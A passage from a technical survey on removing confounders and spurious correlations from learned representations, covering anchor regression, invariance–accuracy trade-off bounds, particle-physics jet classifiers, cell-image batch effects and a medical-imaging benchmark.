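Wang and Jordan add these terms so that they can estimate PNS_j from the data. If C completely determined a feature, all cases with the same C would have the same value of the feature, so the feature's effect could not be separated from that of C. The requirement that the feature vary among cases with the same C is called positivity. The weight penalty is meant to make H depend on only a few inputs, because the separate effects of many highly correlated pixels on the label cannot be estimated. A squared penalty encourages this only indirectly, because it shrinks weights but usually doesn't make them zero.

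One experiment classified the sentiment of reviews from their word counts. The table compares accuracy on ordinary test reviews and on a counterfactual test set, which serves as shifted data.

| Reviews | Logistic regression, ordinary | CAUSAL-REP, ordinary | Logistic regression, shifted | CAUSAL-REP, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-L | 66.9% | 64.5% | 59.1% | 64.2% |
| IMDB-S | 83.6% | 68.2% | 57.0% | 62.1% |
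| Kindle | 85.0% | 61.8% | 46.8% | 57.2% |

CAUSAL-REP gained 5 to 10 points on shifted reviews and lost 2 to 23 points on ordinary ones. Its accuracy was more stable, but on the Kindle reviews this was mostly because it did much worse on the ordinary ones.

Wang and Jordan also trained on celebrity photographs in which pairs of attributes were strongly correlated. CAUSAL-REP beat an ordinary network on all seven pairs. On the five pairs whose correlation was reversed in the test data, CAUSAL-REP's accuracy was only 52% to 59%, compared with 50% to 57% for the ordinary network.

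In classifying goatees, with sex as the spurious attribute, the network trained with the R² term reached 73% and the ordinary network 57%. But a classifier that used the factor model's hidden variables reached 87%, so the inferred C contained a great deal of information about the label. This is a weakness of the approach, because a factor model captures whatever makes the inputs vary together, whether or not it is spurious, and the R² term penalises all of it.

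### Objections to inferred confounders

Most of the criticism concerns the deconfounder. *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) argues that a variable can make the causes independent without removing the confounding. In its simplest example, two causes are independent coin flips, and the outcome that would occur under some fixed treatment is 1 when the flips differ and 0 when they match. The causes are already independent, so a factor model needs no hidden variable. Without confounding, that outcome would be independent of the causes, but the two flips together determine it.

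Wang and Blei (2020), in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, replied that the counterexamples violate the method's assumptions, which they restated. Ogburn and colleagues then accepted that the restated assumptions are enough to control for confounding, but objected that under them the causes determine the substitute confounder exactly. The theory therefore needs averages over cases that cannot exist, such as one where a cause A is 1 and A² is 10.

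D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, had raised two related objections:

- Several factor models can fit the same data and imply different effects. In a linear example, the data were equally compatible with effects of the opposite sign and with effects nearly twice as large as the true ones. Adding more causes did not help.
- Even when only one factor model fits, the data do not determine the effects unless there is no confounding or the researcher restricts the form of the relationship. If the causes reveal C exactly, positivity fails.

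D'Amour recommends measuring proxies of the confounder or reporting every conclusion the data allow. Imai and Jiang (2019), in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, agree that the method needs extra restrictions and warn that these may severely limit its use.

Wang and Jordan answer that their problem has no hidden confounder of this kind. They assume annotators produce the labels by looking only at the input. C then affects the label only through the pixels, and the method needs C only to determine which images could plausibly contain a given feature. For positivity, they rely on the R² penalty and on representations that use few inputs.

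This answers the confounding objection when annotators assign labels from the image, but not when the label is a diagnosis made from a blood test, because the disease then causes both the label and the appearance of the scan. Positivity also remains a restriction. As Wang and Jordan acknowledge, if a spurious feature and a genuine one always occur together in training, CAUSAL-REP will use neither.

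### Environment labels and anchor regression

A dataset that lacks C may still record where or when each case was collected, and some methods treat these places or times as separate environments. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) sets out two assumptions that these methods usually make: the environment has no direct effect on the label, and some set of features predicts the label in the same way in every environment. The second assumption can fail if the distribution of a hidden confounder differs between environments.

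*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) drops both assumptions and allows the environment variable A, called the anchor, to affect the inputs, the label and the hidden confounder. The method instead assumes that all these relationships are linear, that none of the other variables influences A, and that future shifts will act in the same directions as the differences between training environments.

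For a linear prediction bX, anchor regression splits the residual Y − bX into the part that a regression on A explains and the remainder. It then minimises

variance of the remainder + γ × variance of the explained part

When A is a set of hospitals, the explained part is each hospital's average residual. A large γ therefore penalises models that predict too high in some hospitals and too low in others.

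Since the two variances add up to the ordinary squared error, the objective can also be written as

prediction loss + (γ − 1) × variance of the residual explained by A

This has the same form as the penalties in earlier sections, with lambda = γ − 1. But it penalises dependence between the model's errors and the environment, and still allows the representation to vary with the environment.

An example from the paper shows what γ means. Let A be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let the hidden confounder C and two noise terms each have variance 1:

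X = A + C + noise₁

Y = X + 2C + noise₂

The true effect of X on Y is 1, but ordinary least squares overestimates it, because a high X suggests a high C. Substituting the two equations into the residual gives

Y − bX = (1 − b)A + (3 − b)C + (1 − b)noise₁ + noise₂

The environment explains (1 − b)A, which has variance (1 − b)². The objective is therefore

(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + γ(1 − b)²

and its minimum is at b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ).

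Now suppose that in new data an outside influence shifts X by a fixed amount t, in place of A. The residual contains (1 − b)t where it had (1 − b)A, so the mean squared error is

(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + t²(1 − b)²

This is the training objective with t² in place of γ, so minimising the objective minimises the largest error over all shifts up to √γ in either direction. With γ = 5, the model has the smallest possible worst-case error for shifts up to about 2.24, compared with a typical shift of 1 in training.

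| Method | b | Error at t = 0 | Error at t = 1 | Error at t = 2.24 | Error at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regressing A out of X and Y (γ = 0) | 2 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 28.00 |
| Ordinary least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| True effect (γ → ∞) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Predicting with the true effect gives the same error at every t, but it is the best choice of the four only for shifts larger than about 3.5. Regressing the environment out of both variables, which resembles the usual way of removing a measured confounder, gives the model most sensitive to shifts.

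The general proof follows the same steps. In a linear system, the residual is a weighted sum of noise and the environment's effects. A shift v adds (w·v)² to the error, where w holds the weights. Rothenhäusler and colleagues allow every shift v with vvᵀ ⪯ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ, where M contains the effects of A on each variable. Over these shifts, the largest value of (w·v)² is exactly γ times the variance that A explains.

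This condition also limits the direction of the shifts. If the training hospitals differ only in image brightness, no value of γ protects against a change in resolution. If A shifts the hidden confounder instead of X, predicting with the true effect is no longer a safe choice. In one such example, it had a larger error than the other three methods in the table at every shift size.

Anchor regression is easy to compute when the environments are groups. After centring the data, one adds (√γ − 1) times the group's average to every input and label in that group, then runs ordinary least squares. Predicting new cases does not require knowing their environment. For a deep network, one can add the same penalty to the loss, but the guarantee holds only for linear models.

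### Diverse environments and many environments

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how much data a method needs, and from how many environments. In the paper's main model, the inputs have d dimensions. The label depends on k of them in the same way in every environment, and the other d − k are spurious. In environment e, each spurious feature equals the label times a coefficient μ_e, plus noise. The diversity D measures how much these coefficients differ between environments.

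They prove that the number of cases needed per environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (number of environments × D²)

Below about half this number, every method has a substantial error in the worst case. The total number of cases needed across all environments is proportional to k(d − k)/D², so spreading the same total over more environments doesn't help unless it increases D. Doubling D cuts the total needed to a quarter. If all environments have the same coefficients, no amount of data is enough.

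Two very different hospitals can thus be more useful than twenty similar ones. However, the formula requires the environments to differ in every spurious direction, which takes at least d − k + 1 of them. Two environments are enough for one spurious feature, but 16 spurious features need 17 environments. With fewer environments, recovery may still be possible if the spurious features vary together in a simple way, but this result does not guarantee it.

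In simulations, Zhou and colleagues measured the share of the k genuine features that a method found. When they raised D from 0.1 to 0.6, this share rose from 20% to 100%. Random guessing would achieve 20% in their default setting, which has 20 features, 4 of them genuine. In another setting, raising the sample size from 200 to 2,000 increased the share from 70% to 100%.

Their evidence from photographs is weaker. On Waterbirds, where the background is a spurious clue to the type of bird, the "high diversity" setting raised accuracy in the worst group from 74% to 86% with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for a representation on which one classifier is best in every environment. Accuracy rose even more with ordinary training, from 68% to 84%. But the high-diversity setting also removed the shared bias between bird and background, so this comparison does not isolate the effect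 of diversity.

### When the data suffice but computation does not

Zhou and colleagues also prove that the genuine signal can be hard to find even when the data determine it. They construct problems with these properties:

- An exhaustive search finds the signal from a moderate number of cases, meaning one that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.
- Any fast (polynomial-time) algorithm that found it from the same data would also solve a certain sparse-recovery problem, in which the label depends on a hidden combination of a few inputs.

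The hardness result assumes that no fast algorithm can solve the sparse-recovery problem. Zhou and colleagues motivate this assumption with the planted clique problem, the task of finding a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network. But they do not claim that the assumption follows directly from the known results about planted cliques.

In their construction, the spurious feature is easy to detect with only two environments, because its covariance with the label differs between them. Finding the few inputs that carry the genuine signal is hard. There are 4,845 combinations to check when choosing 4 features out of 20, but about 41 billion when choosing 4 out of 1,000.

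The result concerns the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. Comparing correlations one feature at a time can be enough if each spurious feature's correlation with the label clearly varies between environments and each genuine feature's does not. In simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many cases as exhaustive search. The simulations did not use the construction from the proof, so they illustrate the gap but do not test the theorem.

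### What inputs and labels alone cannot reveal

Without a measurement of C, an environment label or some other assumption, even unlimited data and computation cannot identify the spurious feature. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show this with two binary features, X1 and X2, and two environments of equal size:

- In one version, X1 is the cause of Y and agrees with it 75% of the time in both environments. X2 is a spurious effect of Y, which agrees with it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
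- In the other version, X2 is the cause and agrees with Y 85% of the time in both environments. X1 is the spurious effect and agrees with Y 80% and 70% of the time.

In both versions, when the environments are pooled, X1 agrees with Y 75% of the time and X2 agrees with Y 85% of the time. The joint distribution of X1, X2 and Y is also identical, so no algorithm can tell from pooled data which feature to remove. With environment labels, the spurious feature is easy to identify because only its agreement with Y changes between environments. Lin and colleagues prove that such an alternative explanation exists for pooled data in general.

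They also built both versions from images of coloured handwritten digits. The label depended on the digit's shape in one dataset and on its colour in the other, and the label's correlation with the spurious feature reversed in the test data.

| Method | Test accuracy when shape is genuine | Test accuracy when colour is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which infers the environments from an ordinarily trained model | 67.2% | 17.8% |
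| IRM with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Training on the genuine feature only | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL assumes that an ordinarily trained model relies mainly on the spurious feature. It works on the first dataset because that assumption holds there. On the second dataset, the ordinary model relies mainly on the genuine feature, so EIIL removes the wrong one. A good result on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method can find unknown confounders elsewhere.

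Lin and colleagues' own method uses an additional variable, such as when or where each case was collected. It learns to use this variable to divide the cases into environments, choosing the division that maximizes the penalty on unstable features. A hospital that recorded only the date of each scan could use this method, as long as the link between the confounder and the diagnosis changed over time.

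## How much accuracy on familiar data must be given up?

A prediction that is uncorrelated with the confounder C can explain at most 1 − r² of the variance of the label Y, where r is the correlation between Y and C. A linear regression of Y on C splits Y into a predicted part, which has r² of the variance, and a remainder, which has the other 1 − r². A prediction uncorrelated with C is also uncorrelated with the first part, so it can explain only the remainder. The maximum is 91% of the variance when r is 0.3, 64% when r is 0.6 and 19% when r is 0.9.

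This ceiling applies to the prediction, not the representation H, because a nonlinear classifier may recover C from H even when the two are uncorrelated. In the earlier two-scanner example, H was 0 for scanner 0 and −1 or 1 for scanner 1, so H² equals C. If everyone with the disease went to scanner 1 and everyone else to scanner 0, r would be 1 and the ceiling would be zero, yet a classifier that squares H would still label every familiar image correctly. High accuracy after linear removal may therefore only mean that the classifier still uses the confounder. The ceiling holds for every classifier if C is mean-independent of H, because no function of H then correlates with C.

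### Full independence in classification

*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, the theoretical work by Zhao and colleagues from the first section, derives the smallest loss of accuracy that full independence requires. It assumes that the input determines both Y and C, so a perfect classifier exists and any loss of accuracy comes from the representation.

The result is in bits of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A variable that is 1 with probability p has an entropy of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit for an even split and 0.29 bits for a split of 5% to 95%. Suppose that Y and C both have two values, and let D be the difference between the two confounder groups in the rate of positive labels. If H is independent of C, the uncertainty about Y that remains once H is known is at least

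D × entropy(C)

The proof has three steps:

1. Add a random number to H, chosen so that the extended H and C together determine Y. The extended H is still independent of C and has at least as much information about the label.
2. At each value of the extended H, the label is either the same in both groups or differs between them. Where it differs, predicting Y is as hard as guessing C, so the uncertainty is entropy(C).
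3. H has the same distribution in both groups. Their rates of positive labels can therefore differ by D only if at least a share D of the cases have values of H where the label differs between the groups.

An explicit code reaches this minimum. Suppose that two groups of equal size have positive rates of 0.2 and 0.8, so D is 0.6 and the entropy of C is 1 bit. The code gives each case one of three values:

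| Value of H | Share of each group | Members from the 0.2 group | Members from the 0.8 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surely negative | 20% | A random quarter of the negatives | All negatives |
| Surely positive | 20% | All positives | A random quarter of the positives |
| Ambiguous | 60% | The other negatives | The other positives |

Each value is equally common in both groups, so H contains no information about C. The first two values determine the label. An ambiguous case is negative if it comes from the first group and positive if it comes from the second, but H does not distinguish the two. H therefore loses 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 bits of the 1 bit needed to determine the label. The encoder needs each case's group to apply this code, so the input must determine C.

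A classifier that uses this code gets 70% of cases right, because it has to guess the label of the ambiguous 60%. A classifier that used only the group would get 80% right.

No classifier whose predictions are fully independent of the group can exceed 70% accuracy here. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate, their error rates add up to at least D. If that rate is q, the error rate is at least |q − 0.2| in the first group and at least |q − 0.8| in the second, so the two add up to at least 0.6. The proof holds even if the input determines neither the label nor the group.

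The bound on the sum of the error rates does not depend on the sizes of the groups, but overall accuracy does, so a small average loss can hide a large loss in a minority. If the 0.8 group made up only 5% of cases, a classifier could be perfect in the large group, wrong for 60% of the small one, and still be 97% accurate overall. The loss in bits would also fall, from 0.6 to 0.17.

The same bounds apply when C is the environment a case came from. If 10% of patients have a disease in one hospital and 30% in another of equal size, a classifier that predicts the disease at the same rate in both can be at most 90% accurate. Labeling every patient healthy would be 80% accurate.

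### The frontier for numerical labels

Zhao and colleagues also derive a bound for representations that keep some of the confounder. For numerical Y and C, let a be the share of C's variance that H explains. Their Theorem 5.3 is equivalent to

share of Y's variance explained ≤ (√(1 − r²) × √(1 − a) + r × √a)²

for positive r and for a between 0 and r². At a = r² the right side is 1, and allowing more leakage brings no further gain.

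The formula can be pictured by drawing Y and C as arrows, with the cosine of the angle between them equal to their correlation. When r is 0.6, the angle is about 53 degrees. A one-dimensional H is a third arrow. At a right angle to C, it is 37 degrees from Y, and the squared cosine of 37 degrees is 0.64. Turning H towards Y increases the explained variance of Y but also brings H closer to C.

| Share of C's variance that H explains | Ceiling for Y at r = 0.3 | At r = 0.6 | At r = 0.9 |
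|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| 1% | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 5% | 0.99 | 0.835 | 0.39 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 36% | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |

Removing the last traces of the confounder lowers the ceiling the most. When r is 0.6, reducing leakage from 36% to 10% lowers the ceiling by 0.10, and reducing it from 10% to zero lowers it by another 0.26. Going from 1% to zero accounts for 0.09 of that second drop.

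The same thing happens with the three-part code. Suppose the surely negative value covers 28% of the first group instead of 20%, the surely positive value covers 28% of the second group, and the ambiguous share falls to 52% in both groups. H then contains about 0.01 bits of information about the group, and accuracy rises from 70% to 74%.

This steepness is partly due to the unit of measurement. Explained variance is a squared correlation, so a leakage of 1% corresponds to a correlation of 0.1, which is not negligible. Near zero, the ceiling rises roughly in proportion to the correlation. Leakage measured in bits also grows with the square of a small dependence.

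The shape of the frontier also determines what a penalty can achieve. Suppose training minimises the unexplained share of Y's variance plus lambda times the explained share of C's. If r is 0.6 and the whole frontier is attainable, the best representation at a lambda of 1 explains 10% of C's variance and 90% of Y's. At a lambda of 10, it explains 0.2% of C's and 68% of Y's. At every finite lambda, the best representation still explains some of C's variance, because near zero leakage a tiny increase in the penalty term allows a much larger reduction in the prediction loss.

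### When the bound is tight

The ceiling is not always attainable. Zhao and colleagues prove that it can be reached when the features that determine Y and C follow a Gaussian distribution. For example, if Y and C are jointly Gaussian with variance 1 and r is 0.6, then H = Y − 0.6C is independent of C and explains exactly 64% of the variance of Y.

The two groups with positive rates of 0.2 and 0.8 also have a correlation of 0.6 between label and confounder, so the formula again gives a ceiling of 64% of the label's variance. But the three-part code explains only 40%, because it leaves 60% of cases completely uncertain. No independent representation can explain more, because the proof for entropy also applies to variance.

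If the input does not determine Y, the ceiling is the share of Y's variance that the input can explain, minus the loss from requiring independence. If the input determines C, that loss is still at least r². In the earlier linear example with three penalties, the input explained 61% of the variance of Y and r² was 36%. Under the strong marginal penalty, the explained share fell to 25%, the difference between those two figures.

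### Certifying that a representation is worse than necessary

If the frontier is known, we can show when a representation loses more accuracy than necessary. For binary Y and C, a line of attainable compromises runs from the three-part code to H = Y, which keeps all the information about the label and only as much about the confounder as the label itself contains. An encoder can reach any point on the line by choosing at random, for each case, which of the two representations to use, and recording the choice in H.

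A representation is therefore worse than necessary if

(information H has about C) / (information Y has about C) + (remaining uncertainty about Y) / (D × entropy(C)) > 1

All these quantities can be estimated from data. A representation with a value of 1 or less is not necessarily optimal, because better compromises than those on the line may exist, such as the modified code with 74% accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues applied this test to census data, with income above $50,000 as the label and gender as the confounder.

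| Representation | Bits about income | Bits about gender |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression score | 0.170 | 0.103 |
| Linear representation | 0.171 | 0.109 |
| Neural network | 0.216 | 0.092 |
| The same network with an adversary | 0.202 | 0.068 |

All four failed. Income carries only 0.037 bits of information about gender, so a representation that kept everything about income could leak less than any of the four. But this conclusion depends on the input determining the label, and census answers do not determine a person's income, so some of the distance from the frontier is noise that no representation could remove.

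The comparison between the two networks does not depend on that assumption. The adversary removed about a quarter of the information about gender and 6% of the information about income.

On a second dataset, the network predicted law students' undergraduate grades, and gender explained only about 3% of the variance in grades. With the adversary, the variance that the network explained fell from 0.022 to 0.018, a loss of about 10% of the total variance. In theory, removing gender completely should lose about 3%, so this adversary probably removed more than it needed to.

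*On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti, 2021) estimates the trade-off from training data without assuming a perfect classifier. It restricts the encoder to kernel functions and replaces the prediction loss with a measure of dependence between H and Y. The best encoder at each penalty weight then has an exact formula, so the result does not depend on whether gradient descent found a good solution. The method allows one variable to be categorical and the other numerical. It is only near-optimal, and it relies on low-dimensional projections of the data being approximately Gaussian.

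### Conditional independence can be free

These bounds apply to marginal independence. Requiring conditional independence instead does not lower the best achievable accuracy if the input determines the label, because the representation H = Y meets the requirement and allows perfect predictions.

With noisy inputs, conditional independence lowers accuracy on familiar data, because the confounder helps to classify cases that are ambiguous from the genuine features alone. In the linear example, the conditional penalty reduced the share of variance explained from 61% to 50%. Unlike the loss from marginal independence, this loss shrinks as the genuine features become more informative, because it depends on how much information the confounder adds to them.

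### Jet classifiers in particle physics

Particle physicists have measured this loss of accuracy in detail, because they often need classifiers that do not depend on a jet's mass. Kasieczka and Shih penalised dependence on mass only among background jets, so a perfect classifier would have incurred no penalty. Real classifiers are imperfect, and they can infer the mass from other measurements even when it is removed from the inputs.

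Kasieczka and Shih set each classifier's threshold to accept half of the jets from W bosons. They measured how many background jets the classifier rejected for each one it accepted, and how much the selection changed the mass distribution of the background. Rejection fell as independence from mass increased. A convolutional network trained on jet images was more powerful than a small network trained on summary variables, but the two performed about equally at the highest levels of independence. Much of the convolutional network's advantage may therefore have come from information related to mass.

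Rebalancing the training data, by reweighting jets so that W jets and background jets had the same mass distribution, gave a result on the same trade-off curve as the penalty, but the penalty could reach greater independence from mass.

Klein and Golling (2022), in *Decorrelation with Conditional Normalizing Flows*, used the same simulated jets to examine where the lost performance comes from. They trained an ordinary classifier, then transformed its scores so that those of background jets had the same distribution at every mass. In effect, this replaces each score with its rank among background jets of the same mass. The transformation preserves the order of jets with the same mass, so the classifier separates them as well as before.

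The AUROC, which compares random pairs of W and background jets, fell from 0.90 to 0.84. The whole loss came from comparisons between jets of different masses. Between 70 and 100 GeV, around the W boson mass, the transformed classifier rejected more background than the original, which had given higher scores to any jet with a mass close to that of a W, including background jets. The transformed classifier is therefore better for a search that looks for a peak in the mass distribution, despite its lower AUROC.

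The CMS Collaboration at the Large Hadron Collider found something similar for top quarks. In *Identification of heavy, energetic, hadronically decaying particles using machine-learning techniques* (2020), it trained an image classifier on data whose mass distributions had been evened out. When combined with a separate selection on mass, this classifier was almost as sensitive in the top quark's mass range as the one trained without this change, so it had lost little besides the mass, which physicists could add back later.

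For another classifier, DeepAK8, the collaboration used an adversary that predicted the mass of background jets. The standard version separated top quarks from background better than the adversarial one, and the paper calls some drop in accuracy inevitable. *Elaborating Higgs to dimuon decay from gluon fusion* (2024) describes its decorrelation and classification losses as inherently conflicting. The two goals do conflict for imperfect classifiers, but how much accuracy is lost depends heavily on the method.

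*Particle transformers for identifying Lorentz-boosted Higgs bosons* (2026) describes a newer CMS classifier. Instead of penalizing mass dependence, the collaboration simulated Higgs-like particles with masses from 15 to 250 GeV and sampled the training jets so that every class had a similar mass distribution. At the same rate of accepted Higgs jets, this classifier rejected up to ten times as much ordinary background as the adversarial version of DeepAK8, and its selections generally distorted the mass distribution less.

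The new classifier also had a different architecture and more than four times as many parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of replacing the adversary. But it shows that the older classifier was far from the best achievable trade-off. The trade-off curve of a single method therefore gives only an upper limit on how much accuracy must be given up.

### Cell images and batch effects

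The loss was much larger in an experiment on microscope images of breast cancer cells. In *Adjusting for Confounding in Unsupervised Latent Representations of Images* (2018), Glastonbury, Nellåker and colleagues wanted to identify a drug's mechanism of action, the way it affects the cell, from the appearance of treated cells. The laboratory had taken the images over ten weeks, and images from the same week resembled one another, which is called a batch effect. The laboratory had also often imaged drugs with the same mechanism in the same week.

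One study trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short representation and reconstructs the image from it, together with an adversary that predicted the week. For each of 92 treatments, it then predicted the mechanism and, separately, the week from the three nearest neighbours among the other treatments.

| Penalty weight | Accuracy on mechanism | Accuracy on week |
|---|---|---|
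| 0 | 84.8% | 64.1% |
| 1 | 59.8% | 42.4% |
| 50 | 55.4% | 35.9% |
| Chance level | 15.2% | 31.5% |

With a penalty weight of 1, accuracy on the mechanism fell by 25 points, although the week was still somewhat predictable. Raising the weight to 50 lowered accuracy by another 4.3 points, but that difference is only four treatments out of 92 and could easily be chance.

The experiment does not measure the smallest possible loss of accuracy. The autoencoder was trained only to reconstruct images, with no objective for preserving information about the mechanism. An encoder trained on the mechanism as well might have lost less accuracy.

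### Was the lost accuracy real?

Glastonbury and colleagues interpret the drop as an estimate of how much the batch effect had helped the original classifier. The test treatments came from the same ten weeks as their neighbours, so a classifier could find the right mechanism by recognising the week. On this view, part of the lost accuracy came from confounding shared by the training and test data, and would not have carried over to images from a new week.

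The argument is convincing for accuracy that came from the confounder, but we cannot tell from accuracy on familiar data how much of it did. In the chest X-rays of Müller and Berens, 95% of the men and 5% of the women had an effusion. A program that recognises only the patient's sex is 95% accurate, and its accuracy falls to 50% when it can no longer use sex. A perfect effusion detector is 100% accurate, and its accuracy falls to 55% at best if its predictions must be independent of sex. Both lose 45 points on familiar data, but the first loses only accuracy that depended on the unusual mix of patients, while the second loses some of its real ability to detect effusions.

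The accuracy gained from the confounder is also real as long as the confounding stays the same. A hospital that keeps the same scanners and mix of patients would notice the loss of accuracy, whether or not that accuracy came from the confounder.

For the cell images, comparing each treatment only with treatments from other weeks would help distinguish between the two explanations. If the original representation then does no better than the penalised one, the lost accuracy probably came from the batch effect. If it does much better, the adversary removed information about the drugs themselves.

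## When does the penalty raise accuracy on shifted data?

A penalty raises accuracy on shifted data when a model trained without it would have relied on a link between confounder and label that is weaker or reversed in the shifted data. In the earlier linear example, the conditional penalty kept the error the same no matter how the correlation between confounder and label changed after training. Veitch and colleagues prove that this stability holds far beyond the linear example, but only for certain kinds of shift.

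### The conditions for a guarantee

Let P be the training distribution and Q the new one. Veitch and colleagues call them causally compatible if they differ only in the distribution of an unmeasured common cause U, or in the rule that decides which cases enter the data, and if the label is equally common in both. In symbols, P(Y) = Q(Y) and

P = ∫ P(X, Y, C | U, S = 1) dP̃(U)

Q = ∫ P(X, Y, C | U, S̃ = 1) dQ̃(U)

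where S = 1 and S̃ = 1 mean that a case was selected for the training data and for the new data.

Now let f* be the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest average loss in training:

f* = argmin over invariant f of E_P[L(Y, f(X))]

The loss L is squared error or cross-entropy. By their Theorem 4.2, f* is also the best invariant predictor under Q if one of these holds:

1. The label causes the input.
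2. The input causes the label, only selection links C and Y, and the association is purely spurious.
3. The input causes the label, only a common cause links C and Y, the association is purely spurious, and Y = g(W) + g̃(U) + noise, where the noise averages zero at every W.

As before, W is the part of the input that C does not affect, and "purely spurious" means that Y is independent of X given W and C.

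The proof starts from the fact that an invariant predictor can use only W, so the best one is E[Y | W]. When the label causes the input, Bayes' rule gives P(Y | W) from P(W | Y) and P(Y). P(W | Y) is the same under P and Q because W is unrelated to U and to selection once Y is fixed. P(Y) is the same by assumption. W and Y therefore have the same joint distribution, so the error of f* does not change either. In the third case, E[Y | W] is g(W) plus the average of g̃(U). That average equals E[Y] − E[g(W)], and neither term changes.

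Each condition excludes some shifts that are common in practice:

- Fixed causal relations exclude a new hospital whose scanner or staining changes the images in a way that never occurred in training.
- A fixed P(Y) excludes changes in how common a disease is. If a sign appears in 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy ones, a person with the sign has an 80% chance of being ill when half of all people are ill, but only a 31% chance when a tenth are.
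- "Purely spurious" excludes features that C affects and that also matter for the label. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful.
- The additive form excludes interactions between U and W. Suppose readers prefer long reviews of books but short reviews of shoes. A model trained mostly on book reviews would then favour length, which is the wrong rule for a site that mostly sells shoes.

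Veitch and colleagues also assume that W and C are independent in the data or, where the conditional penalty applies, at least independent among cases with the same label. If age affects both a patient's anatomy and the choice of hospital, penalizing dependence on the hospital also removes some harmless information about anatomy.

### Best in the worst case

Theorem 4.2 compares f* only with other invariant predictors, so it does not show that f* beats unpenalised training. Theorem 4.4 compares it with all predictors, by their worst result over every compatible distribution. f* has the lowest worst-case loss,

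f* = argmin over all f of max over Q of E_Q[L(Y, f(X))]

if the conditions of Theorem 4.2 hold, the association is purely spurious, and confounder and label overlap. Overlap means that every value of C in the training data occurs with more than one label.

The proof starts with a model that uses C to do better than f* in training. The model must do better on certain combinations of confounder and label. Selecting cases with the same values of C but different labels then produces a compatible distribution on which the model does worse than f*. Overlap guarantees that such cases exist. Without it, for example if everyone scanned on one machine had the disease, no selection from these data could break the association between machine and disease.

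The theorem fails when the association is not purely spurious. Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and a sign of it is visible only on images from a newer scanner. An invariant predictor cannot use the sign, because changing the scanner would change whether it is visible. If the image contains nothing else of use, the predictor has to give every patient the same diagnosis, so it is right half the time. A model that diagnoses the disease whenever the sign is visible is right for every healthy patient and for every ill patient on the newer scanner. If half of all patients are scanned on the newer scanner, its accuracy is 75% when scanner and disease are unrelated, and at least 50% however they are related.

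The worst case also includes complete reversals of the association. For a milder shift, such as a drop in correlation from 0.6 to 0.4 in the linear example, unpenalised training can still be better. Both theorems are about exactly invariant predictors, whereas a penalty enforces only an independence condition that such predictors satisfy.

### A benchmark on three image datasets

Müller and Berens compared penalties with rebalancing on three datasets. In each, 95% of the training images followed the association between confounder and label, as in the X-ray data described earlier.

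- Handwritten digits: the label was whether the digit was 0–4 or 5–9, and the confounder was whether the strokes were thin or thick.
- Chest X-rays: the label was pleural effusion, and the confounder was the patient's sex.
- Retinal scans: the label was drusen, which are deposits under the retina. The confounder was a filter that the researchers applied to the images to imitate noise from the scanning equipment.

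They trained every network from scratch. They applied the adversary to the whole representation and the other penalties between its two halves, a design that Fay, Cobos and colleagues (2023) had used with mutual information. To rebalance, they showed the networks the rare combinations of label and confounder more often.

Each cell of the table gives the AUROC on the original test set, the balanced one (no association) and the inverted one (association reversed), in that order. The figures are percentages averaged over five training runs, and 50 is chance.

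| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised training | 96 / 95 / 88 | 79 / 79 / 46 | 99 / 92 / 74 |
| Rebalancing | 98 / 97 / 97 | 88 / 88 / 84 | 99 / 96 / 90 |
| Adversary | 98 / 97 / 96 | 83 / 83 / 64 | 99 / 97 / 93 |
| Adversary with rebalancing | 98 / 97 / 96 | 85 / 85 / 72 | 99 / 97 / 92 |
| Distance correlation | 97 / 96 / 92 | 79 / 79 / 49 | 99 / 95 / 88 |
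| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 99 / 98 / 98 | 88 / 88 / 85 | 99 / 99 / 98 |
| MINE | 97 / 96 / 98 | 88 / 88 / 85 | 98 / 97 / 97 |
| MINE with rebalancing | 97 / 96 / 97 | 86 / 86 / 84 | 99 / 98 / 97 |
| MMD between halves | 97 / 96 / 91 | 74 / 74 / 49 | 99 / 94 / 82 |
| MMD between halves, with rebalancing | 98 / 97 / 97 | 82 / 82 / 77 | 99 / 97 / 93 |

Some penalties did little by themselves. On the inverted X-rays, distance correlation scored 49 against 46 for unpenalised training, a difference well within the variation between runs. With rebalancing, it scored 85, probably because rebalancing removes the conflict between marginal independence and accuracy. Without rebalancing, accurate predictions of effusion and of sex are strongly correlated, so the penalty discourages accuracy in both halves.

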